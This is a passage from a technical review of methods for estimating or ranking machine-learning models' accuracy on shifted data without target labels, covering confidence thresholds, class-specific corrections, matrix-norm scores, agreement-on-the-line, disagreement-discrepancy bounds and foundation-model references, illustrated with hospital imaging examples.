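| ImageNet photographs, newly collected or in other styles | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial damage | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images from other years and regions | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews by other reviewers | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Online comments mentioning particular groups | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
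| Living-17, familiar subpopulations | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subpopulations | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, familiar subpopulations | 16.1 | 15.6 | 10.3 |
| Nonliving-26, new subpopulations | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

Living-17 and Nonliving-26 come from BREEDS, a benchmark that groups ImageNet's classes into broader ones. A model might learn the class "dog" from some breeds and then have to recognise others. Outside BREEDS, ATC's average error was between 0.8 and 4.9 points on every kind of shift except the online comments. On new subpopulations, it ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points across four datasets, although ATC was still the best of the methods tested. Errors that large could make it hard to tell a usable model from a useless one. A laboratory would probably see similar errors if its target data contained a tumour subtype that the source data lacked.

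Average confidence and DoC have similar errors in most rows because temperature scaling already removed much of the overconfidence that DoC would correct. Scaling usually helped ATC too, but on artificially damaged ImageNet photographs it raised ATC's error from 2.6 to 4.9 points.

### A separate correction for each class

Using a single temperature or threshold for all classes can give poor accuracy estimates when some classes are much rarer than others, as is common in medical datasets. Models trained on such data tend to be overconfident when they predict the common classes and underconfident when they predict the rare ones.

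Suppose 90% of a model's answers on the source are "healthy", with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 90%. The other 10% are "tumour", with an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 75%. Overall, confidence exceeds accuracy by three points, so DoC subtracts three points. Now suppose half of the answers on the target are "tumour" and nothing else has changed. The true accuracy is 82.5%, but average confidence gives 77.5%, and DoC lowers this further to 74.5%. Correcting each answer separately, by subtracting five points for "healthy" and adding fifteen for "tumour", gives the correct 82.5%.

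*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to temperature scaling, DoC and ATC in a tool called MOVAL. For each class, MOVAL fits a temperature, difference or threshold to the model's accuracy on the source examples it assigns to that class. Each target example then gets the correction for its predicted class. MOVAL can also replace the highest class probability with other measures of confidence, such as entropy. The full version averages the calibrated probabilities from three estimation methods.

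Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on two sets of small photographs with artificially unequal class sizes and on skin lesions from seven further datasets. Class-specific thresholds reduced ATC's average error from 4.38 to 3.50 points, and from 4.45 to 2.93 after temperature scaling. The gains for DoC and for temperature scaling alone were under one point. The full ensemble had an error of 3.09 points, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method. However, they chose a different combination of methods for the ensemble for each task and metric, and a hospital with a new task would have to choose without target labels. Also, 190 of the 197 shifts were artificial damage to small photographs, and only the seven skin-lesion datasets represented real differences between institutions.

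The tool also estimates sensitivity and precision, which matter more than accuracy when one class is rare. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model finds, and precision is the share of its positive answers that are correct. The ensemble's average error was 15.8 points for sensitivity and 24.1 for precision, compared with 19.4 and 27.3 for the best existing methods. Estimates with errors this large would be of little use to a hospital making decisions. MOVAL did better at predicting how well models outline organs and lesions in scans. It reduced the error in the estimated F1 score from 7.1 to 3.4 points for two-dimensional images and from 16.1 to 7.7 for three-dimensional ones.

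MOVAL assumes that each class's correction carries over to the target, and this assumption can fail badly. When a test set contained only the two rarest of ten classes, class-specific corrections reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, still a large error. Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes of scanner, protocol or site, and recommend checking a small labelled sample when the shift may be more severe.

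### The spread of predictions over classes

A model may still be confident when it fails on new data. For example, a tissue classifier might label every image with a new stain "tumour" with a confidence of 0.99. Average confidence would put its accuracy at 99%, and ATC would probably give a high estimate too. But anyone who looked at the predictions would notice the problem, since a hospital rarely sends only images of tumours.

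Deng and colleagues call this missing information dispersity, meaning how widely the predictions spread over the classes. One score that combines it with confidence is the nuclear norm. To compute it, put the model's probabilities in a matrix with one row for each of the n inputs and one column for each of the k classes. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of this matrix measure how far its rows extend in different directions. The score is their sum, scaled so that it can't exceed 1:

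nuclear norm score = (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) / √(min(n, k) · n)

With four photographs and two classes, three extreme cases give:

| The model's predictions | Average confidence | Nuclear norm score |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, two photographs in each class | 1 | 1 |
| Certain, all four in the same class | 1 | 0.71 |
| Undecided between the classes on all four | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Unlike average confidence, the nuclear norm can distinguish the first case from the second. With nine tissue types, it penalizes a model more for always giving the same answer, and the score falls to 0.33.

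Information maximisation combines the same two properties. It takes the entropy of the average prediction, which is high when the model uses all the classes, and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions, which is low when each prediction is confident.

MaNo is another matrix norm, but it measures only confidence. It converts the logits into positive numbers qᵢⱼ that add up to 1 for each input, then computes:

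MaNo score = (Σᵢⱼ qᵢⱼ⁴ / nk)^¼

The fourth power makes large values count for much more than small ones, so the score is high when the model's predictions are confident. Usually the qᵢⱼ are the ordinary probabilities. If these are on average too close to uniform, MaNo replaces the exponential eᶻ with 1 + z + z²/2 when converting logits to probabilities, which grows more slowly for large logits. Each input contributes to the sum separately, so the score doesn't show whether the model predicts one class or all of them.

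GdScore (2025) is based on gradient norms, which also depend on the model's internal features. The gradient norm measures how strongly a training step would change the final layer if the model's own answer were treated as the correct label. For one input, it equals the length of the feature vector multiplied by the distance between the predicted probabilities and complete certainty. A large norm therefore means that the model is unsure, that the feature vector is long, or both.

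Deng and colleagues compared twelve scores on both tasks, predicting one model's accuracy across datasets and ranking many models on one dataset. The table gives R² for the first task and Spearman's rank correlation for the second, each averaged over several groups of datasets. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that a linear fit to the score explains.

| Score | One model, many datasets (R²) | Many models, one dataset (rank correlation) |
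|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.863 | 0.656 |
| DoC | 0.865 | 0.746 |
| ATC | 0.891 | 0.760 |
| MaNo | 0.882 | 0.667 |
| Information maximisation | 0.964 | 0.677 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.984 | 0.883 |

The nuclear norm did best on both tasks, but its lead in ranking depended on the data. On six variants of ImageNet, ATC was slightly better, with an average correlation of 0.942 against 0.935. On Camelyon17, where models decide whether tissue slides contain tumours, the nuclear norm was far ahead. Its correlation across 45 models on a shifted test set was 0.77, while DoC and ATC reached only 0.05 and 0.11, too low to be much use. This result is more relevant to the hospital in our example than tests on everyday photographs.

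The nuclear norm also implicitly assumes that the true classes are about equally common. Suppose 90% of the photographs show healthy tissue. A model that classifies every photograph correctly with complete certainty scores 0.89. A model that predicts "tumour" for half of them, also with complete certainty, scores 1, although its accuracy can't be more than 60%.

Deng and colleagues tested the effect of class imbalance by making versions of the damaged ImageNet photographs with increasingly unequal classes. The nuclear norm and similar scores remained reliable while the rarest class was at least 0.4 times as common as the most frequent one, and became less reliable below that. Average confidence and DoC remained reliable at every level of imbalance. On a collection of wildlife photographs with very unequal classes, the nuclear norm still ranked models well, with a correlation of 0.88, but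 MaNo reached 0.93 and average confidence 0.91. Information maximisation had a correlation of −0.19, slightly worse than random. A laboratory that expects one tissue type to dominate should therefore be wary of scores that reward an even spread of predictions across classes.

No score of this kind can detect a model that consistently swaps two classes. A model that labels every tumour healthy and all healthy tissue a tumour has the same confidence and spread as a perfect model.

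### Fitting accuracy to the size of the shift

Converting a nuclear norm score into an accuracy requires datasets on which both are known, because a score of 0.71 doesn't mean that the model is 71% accurate. One way to get these datasets is to corrupt the images in a labelled dataset in many ways, such as by blurring them. A blurred photograph of a tumour still shows a tumour, so the original labels still apply.

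Weijian Deng and Liang Zheng introduced this approach in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2021), under the name AutoEval. Their method makes many altered copies of a labelled dataset. For each copy, it records the model's accuracy and the distance between the model's feature vectors for the copy and for the original data. It then fits a function that predicts accuracy from distance. To estimate accuracy on a new dataset, the user measures its distance from the original data and applies the function. For example, if the fitted line started at 85% and fell one percentage point per unit of distance, a dataset at a distance of 15 would get an estimate of 70%.

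The distance is the Fréchet distance, which summarises each set of feature vectors by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ:

distance² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. It measures how far the data have moved but not whether they have become harder. If the source photographs are slightly dark, better or worse lighting could move the features equally far, and the fitted line would predict the same accuracy for both.

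Confidence seems to be a better input for such a regression. Kivimäki and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Guillory and colleagues used artificially altered datasets to fit a regression that predicts accuracy from the difference of confidences. It predicted accuracy on other shifted datasets better than regressions on the Fréchet distance and similar measures. Average confidence, without any regression, also beat all the regressions on distances.

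The nuclear norm also works well as an input. Deng and colleagues fitted a line to one model's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs, using the nuclear norm as the input, and datasets with natural shifts were close to that line. When the input was ATC or DoC instead, drawings and a collection of objects photographed in varied settings were further from the line.

Every method of this kind depends on the altered copies resembling the real shift. Garg and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, using the BREEDS datasets. They fitted a line from DoC's estimates to true accuracy on shifted photographs of familiar subpopulations, then applied it to new subpopulations. On Living-17, the line reduced DoC's average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was 10.2 points without any fitting. Parallel tests on all four datasets gave these average errors:

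| New subpopulations | DoC | DoC with fitted line | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 24.3 | 13.7 | 10.1 |
| Nonliving-26 | 29.9 | 18.1 | 19.4 |
| Entity-13 | 22.2 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| Entity-30 | 24.7 | 12.3 | 10.2 |

The fitted line was much better than DoC alone, even though it was fitted on a different kind of shift from the one tested. It was still worse than ATC on three of the four datasets, despite using labelled data from dozens of shifted test sets that ATC didn't need. These tests used differences of confidence, so they don't directly show how well AutoEval's Fréchet distance would have done. But AutoEval has the same underlying problem, because blurring or recolouring a picture of a dog doesn't change its breed.

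### Ranking models that answer in words

Many newer models answer questions about images in free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so they don't produce a table of class probabilities. *Ranked from Within* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adapts uncertainty scores to these large multimodal models and uses the scores to rank 47 of them on nine visual question-answering benchmarks.

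Such a model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each token it could write next. If pⱼ is the probability of the jth token it actually wrote, and the answer has J tokens, one measure of uncertainty is:

average uncertainty = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_J) / J

An answer whose two tokens had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 has an average uncertainty of 0.40. Another version uses only the least likely token, which gives 0.69 here. Others use only the first token or the last one before the end of the answer, or replace the log-probability with the entropy over the whole vocabulary. The user computes the uncertainty for each question, combines the results into one score per model, and ranks the least uncertain model first.

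Tu and colleagues also measured consistency by having each model answer the same question five more times with some randomness and comparing the new answers with the original. BERTScore, a common measure of similarity, gave the answers "A" and "B" a similarity of 0.998, even though they are different answers in a multiple-choice test, so the researchers included the full text of each option. They also adapted ATC, using an existing benchmark with known answers to set the threshold.

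Ranking the models by their scores on another benchmark was unreliable because the correlation between benchmarks varied widely. Scores that used token probabilities were more dependable across tasks, although how well each method worked depended on the type of question, such as multiple choice or free text. In the paper's opening example, the rank correlation between the label-free score and true performance is 0.92.

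A ranking by token probabilities is easy to distort. If a developer rescales a model's logits to make its probabilities more extreme, the model will look more certain and move up the ranking, although its most likely token at each step stays the same. Differences in training could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. The method also requires access to the probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. Consistency scores need only the answers, but a model that makes the same mistake every time also gets a perfect score.

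## Checking a model against other models

Two models that give different answers for the same photograph can't both be right. If they disagree on 30% of the target photographs, their error rates add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is wrong on 15% or more.

Two models that make the same mistakes never disagree, so the amount of disagreement between models puts no upper limit on their error. A method that estimates accuracy from disagreement therefore has to assume something about how much the models' mistakes overlap.

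### Disagreement between two training runs

*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that two neural networks with the same design, trained on the same data, disagreed on new data from the same distribution about as often as each was wrong. The networks differed only in random details such as their starting weights or the order of the training examples. In one test on CIFAR-10, networks with different starting weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the images. When the networks also had separate training sets, the figures were 33.6% and 34.8%.

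Their explanation is calibration, but of the whole group of possible networks instead of a single one. Imagine that a laboratory trains many copies of its tumour classifier and picks out the photographs that 80% of the copies label "tumour". The group is calibrated if 80% of these photographs do show tumours. Two copies chosen at random disagree when one answers "tumour" and the other "healthy", which happens 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. A single copy is wrong when it answers "healthy" for a tumour (0.8 × 0.2) or "tumour" for healthy tissue (0.2 × 0.8), which also comes to 32%. The same is true for any share q of the copies:

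expected disagreement = 2q(1 − q) = expected error

Since the two are equal for every q, they are equal for the whole dataset. A majority vote of the copies would be wrong on only 20% of these photographs, so disagreement estimates the error of a single copy, not of the vote.

The equality fails if the group is overconfident. If only 60% of the photographs in the example showed tumours, the copies would still disagree on 32% of them, but a single copy would be wrong on 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%.

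Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that calibration is least reliable when people most need the estimate. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on that dataset's test set and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. On both, calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Checking calibration on the target dataset requires labels, and a user who had them could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Kirsch and Gal also show that the expected disagreement is the error rate implied by the group's probabilities, so this method is closely related to average confidence.

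Disagreement still tracked error in some of the tests on shifted data. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on pictures in one of four styles (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the other three. For pre-trained networks, disagreement roughly matched error in nine of the twelve combinations. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs. In Kirsch and Gal's experiments, error rose almost in a straight line with disagreement even as calibration deteriorated, so calibration does not explain that relationship.

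### Accuracy and agreement on the same line

Another method compares models of different designs and doesn't need them to be calibrated. It builds on a pattern that John Miller and colleagues described in 2021 and called accuracy-on-the-line. In a plot of models' target accuracy against their source accuracy, the points lie almost on a straight line for many combinations of source and target. When the points do, model selection is easy, because the models with the highest source accuracy also tend to have the highest target accuracy. But drawing the line requires target labels.

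Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate the line relating source accuracy to target accuracy without target labels. For pairs of models, they plotted agreement on the source against agreement on the target. Whenever the accuracies lay close to a line, the agreements also lay close to a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

Both plots use a rescaling called the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹. It converts a share p into the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.98 becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near 0 and 1, which makes the points fit a line better. With a for the slope and b for the intercept:

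Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b

The simpler of their two procedures, ALine-S, follows directly:

1. Run all the models on the source and target inputs, and calculate how often each pair agrees on each dataset.
2. Apply the probit transform to the agreements and fit a line, which gives a and b.
3. Put each model's source accuracy into the first equation and convert the result back into a share.

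With a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3, the calculation for a model with a source accuracy of 0.90 is as follows. The probit of 0.90 is 1.28, and 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.3 = 0.73. About 0.77 of the area under a standard normal curve lies to the left of 0.73, so the estimated target accuracy is 77%. A model with a source accuracy of 0.80 would get an estimate of 65%.

If the slope is positive, ALine-S always ranks the models in order of source accuracy. The other procedure, ALine-D, can change the order, because it also uses how often each particular model agrees with the others on the target. It combines the two equations above into one for every pair of models, A and B:

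[Φ⁻¹(target accuracy of A) + Φ⁻¹(target accuracy of B)] / 2 = Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a · ([Φ⁻¹(source accuracy of A) + Φ⁻¹(source accuracy of B)] / 2 − Φ⁻¹(source agreement))

The user can measure everything on the right-hand side. Forty models give 780 such equations for 40 unknown accuracies, and ALine-D solves for the accuracies by least squares. The method needs at least three models.

Suppose that, in a large set of models, every pair that includes model A falls 0.1 below the line on the probit scale, while all other pairs are on it. Model A evidently disagrees with the others more often on the target than expected from its source results. ALine-D lowers A's estimated accuracy by about 0.2 on the probit scale, twice the shortfall, because it attributes none of the shortfall to the other model in each pair. If A's source accuracy is 90%, its estimated target accuracy drops from 77% to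 about 70%.

### How ALine did in its first tests

In 2022, Baek and colleagues tested the procedures on collections of neural networks, most of which contained 150 or more networks. The table gives the average error in percentage points for eight of the ten target datasets, with ATC and plain disagreement for comparison.

| Target data | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | Disagreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
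| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2, newly collected photographs | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2, newly collected photographs | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 1.45 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| Satellite images from other years and regions | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| Microscope images of cells (RxRx1) | 0.27 | 0.52 | 2.97 | 8.69 |
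| Camelyon17, tissue slides from another hospital | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam, wildlife photographs from other cameras | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

Accuracy was on a line for every dataset except Camelyon17 and iWildCam. ALine-D's average error was between about 0.3 and 4 points on the datasets with a line, and about 5 points on each of the other two. That was still much better than ATC, although average confidence did slightly better than ALine-D on iWildCam, with an error of 4.46 points. Baek and colleagues could not explain why ALine-D worked as well as it did without a line.

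Plain disagreement, which uses the rate at which two models disagree as an estimate of their error rate, did worse than ALine-D on every dataset. ALine assumes only that agreement and accuracy change in the same way between source and target.

A user can estimate one model's performance without training dozens of others. Baek and colleagues saved copies of a single network at intervals during its training and used them as the comparison models. The estimates were off by an average of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2, which is worse than with independently trained networks but still useful.

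Accuracy and agreement seemed to share a line only for neural networks. For random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and several other kinds of model, accuracy under artificial fog fell on the same line as for neural networks, but agreement followed a line with a different slope and intercept. Applying ALine to random forests would therefore give the wrong line for accuracy. No theory predicted the match for neural networks or its absence for the other models.

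### What the agreement plot can and cannot show

The user can look at the agreement plot before trusting the estimates. For the six datasets with tight accuracy lines that Baek and colleagues examined in detail, a line accounted for at least 97% of the variation in agreement. It accounted for only 23% on Camelyon17 and 42% on iWildCam, where accuracy did not fall on a line either. This check is an advantage over ATC and average confidence, which come with no comparable warning.

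A tight agreement line doesn't guarantee a good estimate, though. On CIFAR-10.2, both lines fitted almost perfectly, but they had different intercepts and different slopes (0.84 for agreement and 0.77 for accuracy). For a model with a source accuracy of 90%, the agreement line gives an estimate of 80% and the accuracy line gives 76%, a gap that can't be detected from the unlabelled data.

The plot also contains no information about the correct answers. If pathologists moved the boundary between two grades of disease, the models' answers and the agreement plot would stay the same, but the models' accuracies would change.

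It would be worse if the accuracy line sloped downwards, because the best models on the source would then be the worst on the target. Baek and colleagues mention that other researchers had found curved and even negative relationships between source and target accuracy, but they left these cases for future study. Their proposed check assumes that whenever source and target accuracy are not linearly related, source and target agreement are not either, as they had seen on their own datasets.

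A hypothetical set of models shows how this could go wrong. Each model classifies photographs as tumour or healthy tissue, using the tissue itself for some photographs and the type of slide mount for the rest. Classifying by tissue is correct 80% of the time in both the source and the target. Classifying by mount is correct 95% of the time in the source but only 50% in the target, where the mount is unrelated to disease.

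| Photographs on which the model uses the mount | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 87.5% | 65% |
| All | 95% | 50% |

The accuracy line slopes downwards. Now assume that, for any two models, one uses the mount on every photograph where the other does, plus some more. The two can then disagree only on those extra photographs, where one uses the mount and the other uses the tissue. The more of these there are, the less the models agree on both the source and the target. The agreement plot is therefore a nearly straight line that slopes upwards. ALine-S would detect no problem and would rank the models in exactly the reverse of the correct order.

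Real models are unlikely to behave this neatly, but relying on shortcuts like the slide mount could plausibly cause a reversal. If a laboratory knows of such a shortcut, a good agreement fit is not evidence that the models are unaffected by it.

### Fine-tuned foundation models

Many current models start from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, and are adapted to a particular task by further training, called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is usually brief, so several fine-tuned copies of one foundation model may make nearly the same mistakes. If they agree almost as often on the target as on the source, the agreement line lies close to the diagonal, and ALine predicts that accuracy will hardly fall.

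*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways of making the copies more diverse: starting each copy with different random weights in its final layer, showing it the training data in a different order, or training it on a different random tenth of the data. Only varying the final layer's starting weights reliably put agreement and accuracy on the same line.

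The table shows ALine-D's average error relative to the true score. If the true accuracy is 50%, a relative error of 10% is five percentage points, so these numbers are not comparable with those from the 2022 tests.

| Target data | Random final layer | Different data order | Different data subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial damage | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
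| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| Logical relations between sentences (SNLI) | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

In the image tests, the copies were linear classifiers trained on the features of CLIP, a vision-language model. Some linear classifiers can share the line, which suggests that it isn't special to neural networks after all. The researchers had no theory of why the final layer matters so much. Their results also reverse the pattern that Jiang and colleagues found without a distribution shift, where disagreement was closest to the error rate when the models were trained on separate data.

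Mixing copies of different foundation models also worked for language tasks. Models fine-tuned from the OPT, GPT and Llama families all lay on the same accuracy line, and their agreements lay on a matching one. With random final layers and several base models, ALine-D's relative error on four shifted question-answering datasets was between 1.6% and 6.3%, compared with 4.0% to 24.4% for ATC. However, ATC had to estimate a stricter score, because it has no simple version for the score that ALine estimated. For vision models, earlier research found that different pre-training data can put models on different accuracy lines.

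The results on images were less one-sided. On ImageNetV2, ATC had a relative error of 3.0%, compared with 8.4% for ALine-D. For this comparison, the researchers had already removed datasets where a line accounted for 95% or less of the variation in agreement, which again included Camelyon17.

ALine did not reliably predict the performance of different pre-trained models when the researchers applied it without any fine-tuning. This is a serious limitation for the hospital laboratory, because a zoo of published VLMs for zero-shot classification consists of such models. The laboratory could fine-tune copies of a VLM on labelled source photographs, but ALine would then estimate the accuracy of those copies, not of the original model.

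### Training a critic to disagree

A zoo may not contain a model that disagrees where the model being checked is wrong. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) instead trains a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the model on the source and disagree with it as much as possible on the target. The disagreement discrepancy is the critic's disagreement with the model on the target minus its disagreement on the source.

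The true labels have a discrepancy too. The model disagrees with them on a certain share of the source, which is its source error, and on a certain share of the target, which is its target error. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of samples:

target error ≤ source error + critic's discrepancy + √[(nₛ + 4nₜ) · ln(1/δ) / (2nₛnₜ)]

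The last term allows for chance in samples of nₛ source and nₜ target inputs. For example, if a model has a source error of 10% and a critic disagrees with it on 3% of the source photographs and 25% of the target photographs, the discrepancy is 22 points. With 2,000 source photographs, 10,000 target photographs and δ = 0.01, the allowance for chance is 7 points. The model's target error is then at most 10 + 22 + 7 = 39%, so its target accuracy is at least 61%.

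The critic has to be restricted. If it could be any function, it could agree with the model on every source photograph and disagree on every target photograph, and the bound would be useless. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear classifiers on the model's features or on its raw class scores. They argue that the true labels are not chosen to make the model look bad, so for some linear critic, disagreement with the model should rise from source to target by at least as much as the model's error does. This is plausible, but the bound depends almost entirely on it, which is why the paper's title includes the word "almost". As they point out, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from the terms that allow for chance.

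They tested the bound on 11 collections of images. The table leaves out models trained with domain-adversarial methods.

| Method | Average error in points | Cases in which it did not overstate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% |
| Bound, critic uses features | 28.1 | 100% |
| Bound, critic uses class scores | 15.0 | 99% |
| Same, without the allowance for chance | 8.3 | 76% |

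ATC's estimates were closer to the true accuracy on average, but they were too high in 70% of cases. The bound is more useful to a hospital that needs at least 75% accuracy and would do harm by deploying a worse model. It is less useful for choosing between two models with bounds of 61% and 64%, because the gap between the bound and the true accuracy can differ between models by more than three points.

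Domain-adversarial training makes a model's features for source and target inputs as hard to tell apart as possible. This makes it hard for a critic to agree with the model on source inputs while disagreeing with it on target inputs, whether or not the model's answers are right. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore expected the bound to fail more often for such models. With a critic trained on the class scores, it held in only 75% of cases.

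Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a separate problem in how the critic learns. A count of disagreements changes in jumps, so training can't maximise it directly and minimises a smooth penalty instead. The 2023 penalty compares the critic's score for the model's answer with the average of its scores for the other classes. Suppose the critic gives the model's answer a score of 1 and the other two classes scores of 2 and −1. The critic already disagrees with the model, because its highest score is for a different class. But the other two scores average only 0.5, so the penalty still treats the input as an agreement.

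They proved that with more than two classes, minimising this penalty can miss the largest discrepancy even with unlimited data. The critic's discrepancy is then too small, so the bound may overstate the model's accuracy. Their replacement penalty is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic assigns to the model's answer. In almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and shift, the new penalty reached the largest discrepancy found. With only two classes, such as tumour and healthy, the old and new penalties are equivalent.

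The replacement didn't fully repair the bound. With either penalty, the true error exceeded the bound more often than δ allows when Marchant and colleagues set δ to a small value, so δ = 0.01 can't be relied on as a 99% guarantee. Some of their models used domain-adversarial training, which may partly explain the excess.

### A foundation model as a second opinion

All the comparisons so far involve models trained on the same source data or critics built on the model's own features, which may share its blind spots. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, add a general VLM that has never seen the source data. Their method, Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP), estimates the accuracy of one model in five steps:

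1. Run the model and the VLM on the target images. The VLM answers by zero-shot classification.
2. Choose a temperature for the VLM that brings its probabilities as close as possible to the model's, averaged over the target images.
3. For each image, mix the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to whichever is more confident.
4. Multiply the model's probability for each class by the mixed probability for that class, and add up the products. This is the image's score.
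5. Convert the scores into an estimated target error with a threshold set on the source images, as in ATC.

Suppose the model gives a tumour probability of 0.9. If the VLM gives 0.7, the mixed probability is 0.81 and the score is 0.75. If the VLM gives 0.3, the mixed probability is 0.64 and the score falls to 0.61. The model is equally confident in both cases, so ATC would treat them alike, but FRAP is more likely to count the model's answer as wrong in the second case.

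With CLIP as the VLM, FRAP had the lowest average error of ten methods across 18 test sets, at 6.53 points. The next best method, which uses optimal transport, was close behind at 6.72, and FRAP was the best on only six of the 18 sets. ATC averaged about 8.5 points, and plain disagreement had the highest error, at 14.87.

Further tests make it less clear how much the VLM helps. When the researchers replaced CLIP's probabilities with random ones, the average error rose only to 8.10 points, still slightly lower than ATC's. Treating CLIP's answers as the correct labels gave an error of 10.32. The second step can also increase the error. With SigLIP, another VLM, FRAP's average error was 7.32 points, but it fell to 5.65, the lowest average reported, when the researchers skipped that step and used a fixed temperature.

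Results also depended on whether the VLM worked well on the kind of image being tested. On newly collected versions of CIFAR-10, which show everyday objects, FRAP with CLIP was off by 2.1 points and ATC by at least 12. On handwritten digits, however, FRAP was off by 12.4 points and average confidence by only 2.0. A hospital might do better with a pathology VLM as the reference, but Li and colleagues did not test one, and they leave open how to choose the reference model.

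### Ranking medical models by pseudo-label discrepancy

Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026) address the hospital's selection problem more directly in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*. They rank VLMs for chest X-rays with a score from SUDO, an earlier framework by Kiyasseh and colleagues for evaluating clinical AI without labels. The score compares the VLMs with small throwaway classifiers trained on deliberately made-up labels.

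The task is to detect pneumonia. A candidate model first gives every target X-ray a probability of pneumonia, and the method sorts the X-rays by this probability into, say, ten groups of equal size. For each group, it trains two classifiers on the X-rays' feature vectors:

- The first treats the whole group as healthy and learns to separate it from source X-rays that show pneumonia.
- The second treats the whole group as pneumonia and learns to separate it from healthy source X-rays.

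The method measures both classifiers' area under the curve (AUC) on other labelled source X-rays. AUC is the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random healthy one. If the group really is healthy, the first classifier was trained on correct labels and should do well. The second was trained to separate healthy X-rays from other healthy X-rays, which doesn't help it find pneumonia. A large difference in AUC therefore suggests that the group consists mostly of one class. If the group mixes the two classes, both classifiers were trained on partly wrong labels and the difference is small.

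A good model should put healthy X-rays at one end of the ordering and X-rays showing pneumonia at the other. The final score is the area under a curve of the average absolute difference, calculated first for the most extreme groups and then with groups nearer the middle gradually added. Because the differences are absolute, a model that consistently swapped the two classes would score as well as one that got them right.

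Larrea and colleagues ranked five medical models and an ordinary CLIP model. They used three labelled source datasets from the United States in turn, with PadChest, a Spanish collection, as the target. They tested each model both with zero-shot classification and with a small network trained on its features with source labels. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation with the models' true AUC on the target, using ten groups. It also shows the obvious alternative of ranking the models by their AUC on the source.

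| Source and type of classification | Pseudo-label discrepancy | Source AUC |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, zero-shot | 0.714 | 0.943 |
| MIMIC-CXR, trained network | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14, zero-shot | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14, trained network | 0.943 | 0.829 |
| CheXpert, zero-shot | 0.943 | 0.886 |
| CheXpert, trained network | 0.943 | 0.943 |

Ranking by source AUC was at least as good in four of the six rows. With only six models, a correlation of 0.943 means the predicted order has one pair of neighbours swapped, so most of these differences amount to one or two swaps.

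Pseudo-label discrepancy did better than source AUC when there were few labelled source X-rays for testing. With 100 test X-rays from the NIH data and trained networks, its average correlation was 0.911, compared with 0.749 for source AUC. With 50 from CheXpert it was 0.880 against 0.706, and with 50 from MIMIC-CXR 0.683 against 0.605. Larrea and colleagues reduced only the number of X-rays used for testing. The method still had all the labelled X-rays set aside for training, about 30,000 for MIMIC-CXR, so a hospital with 50 labelled X-rays in total would be much worse off.

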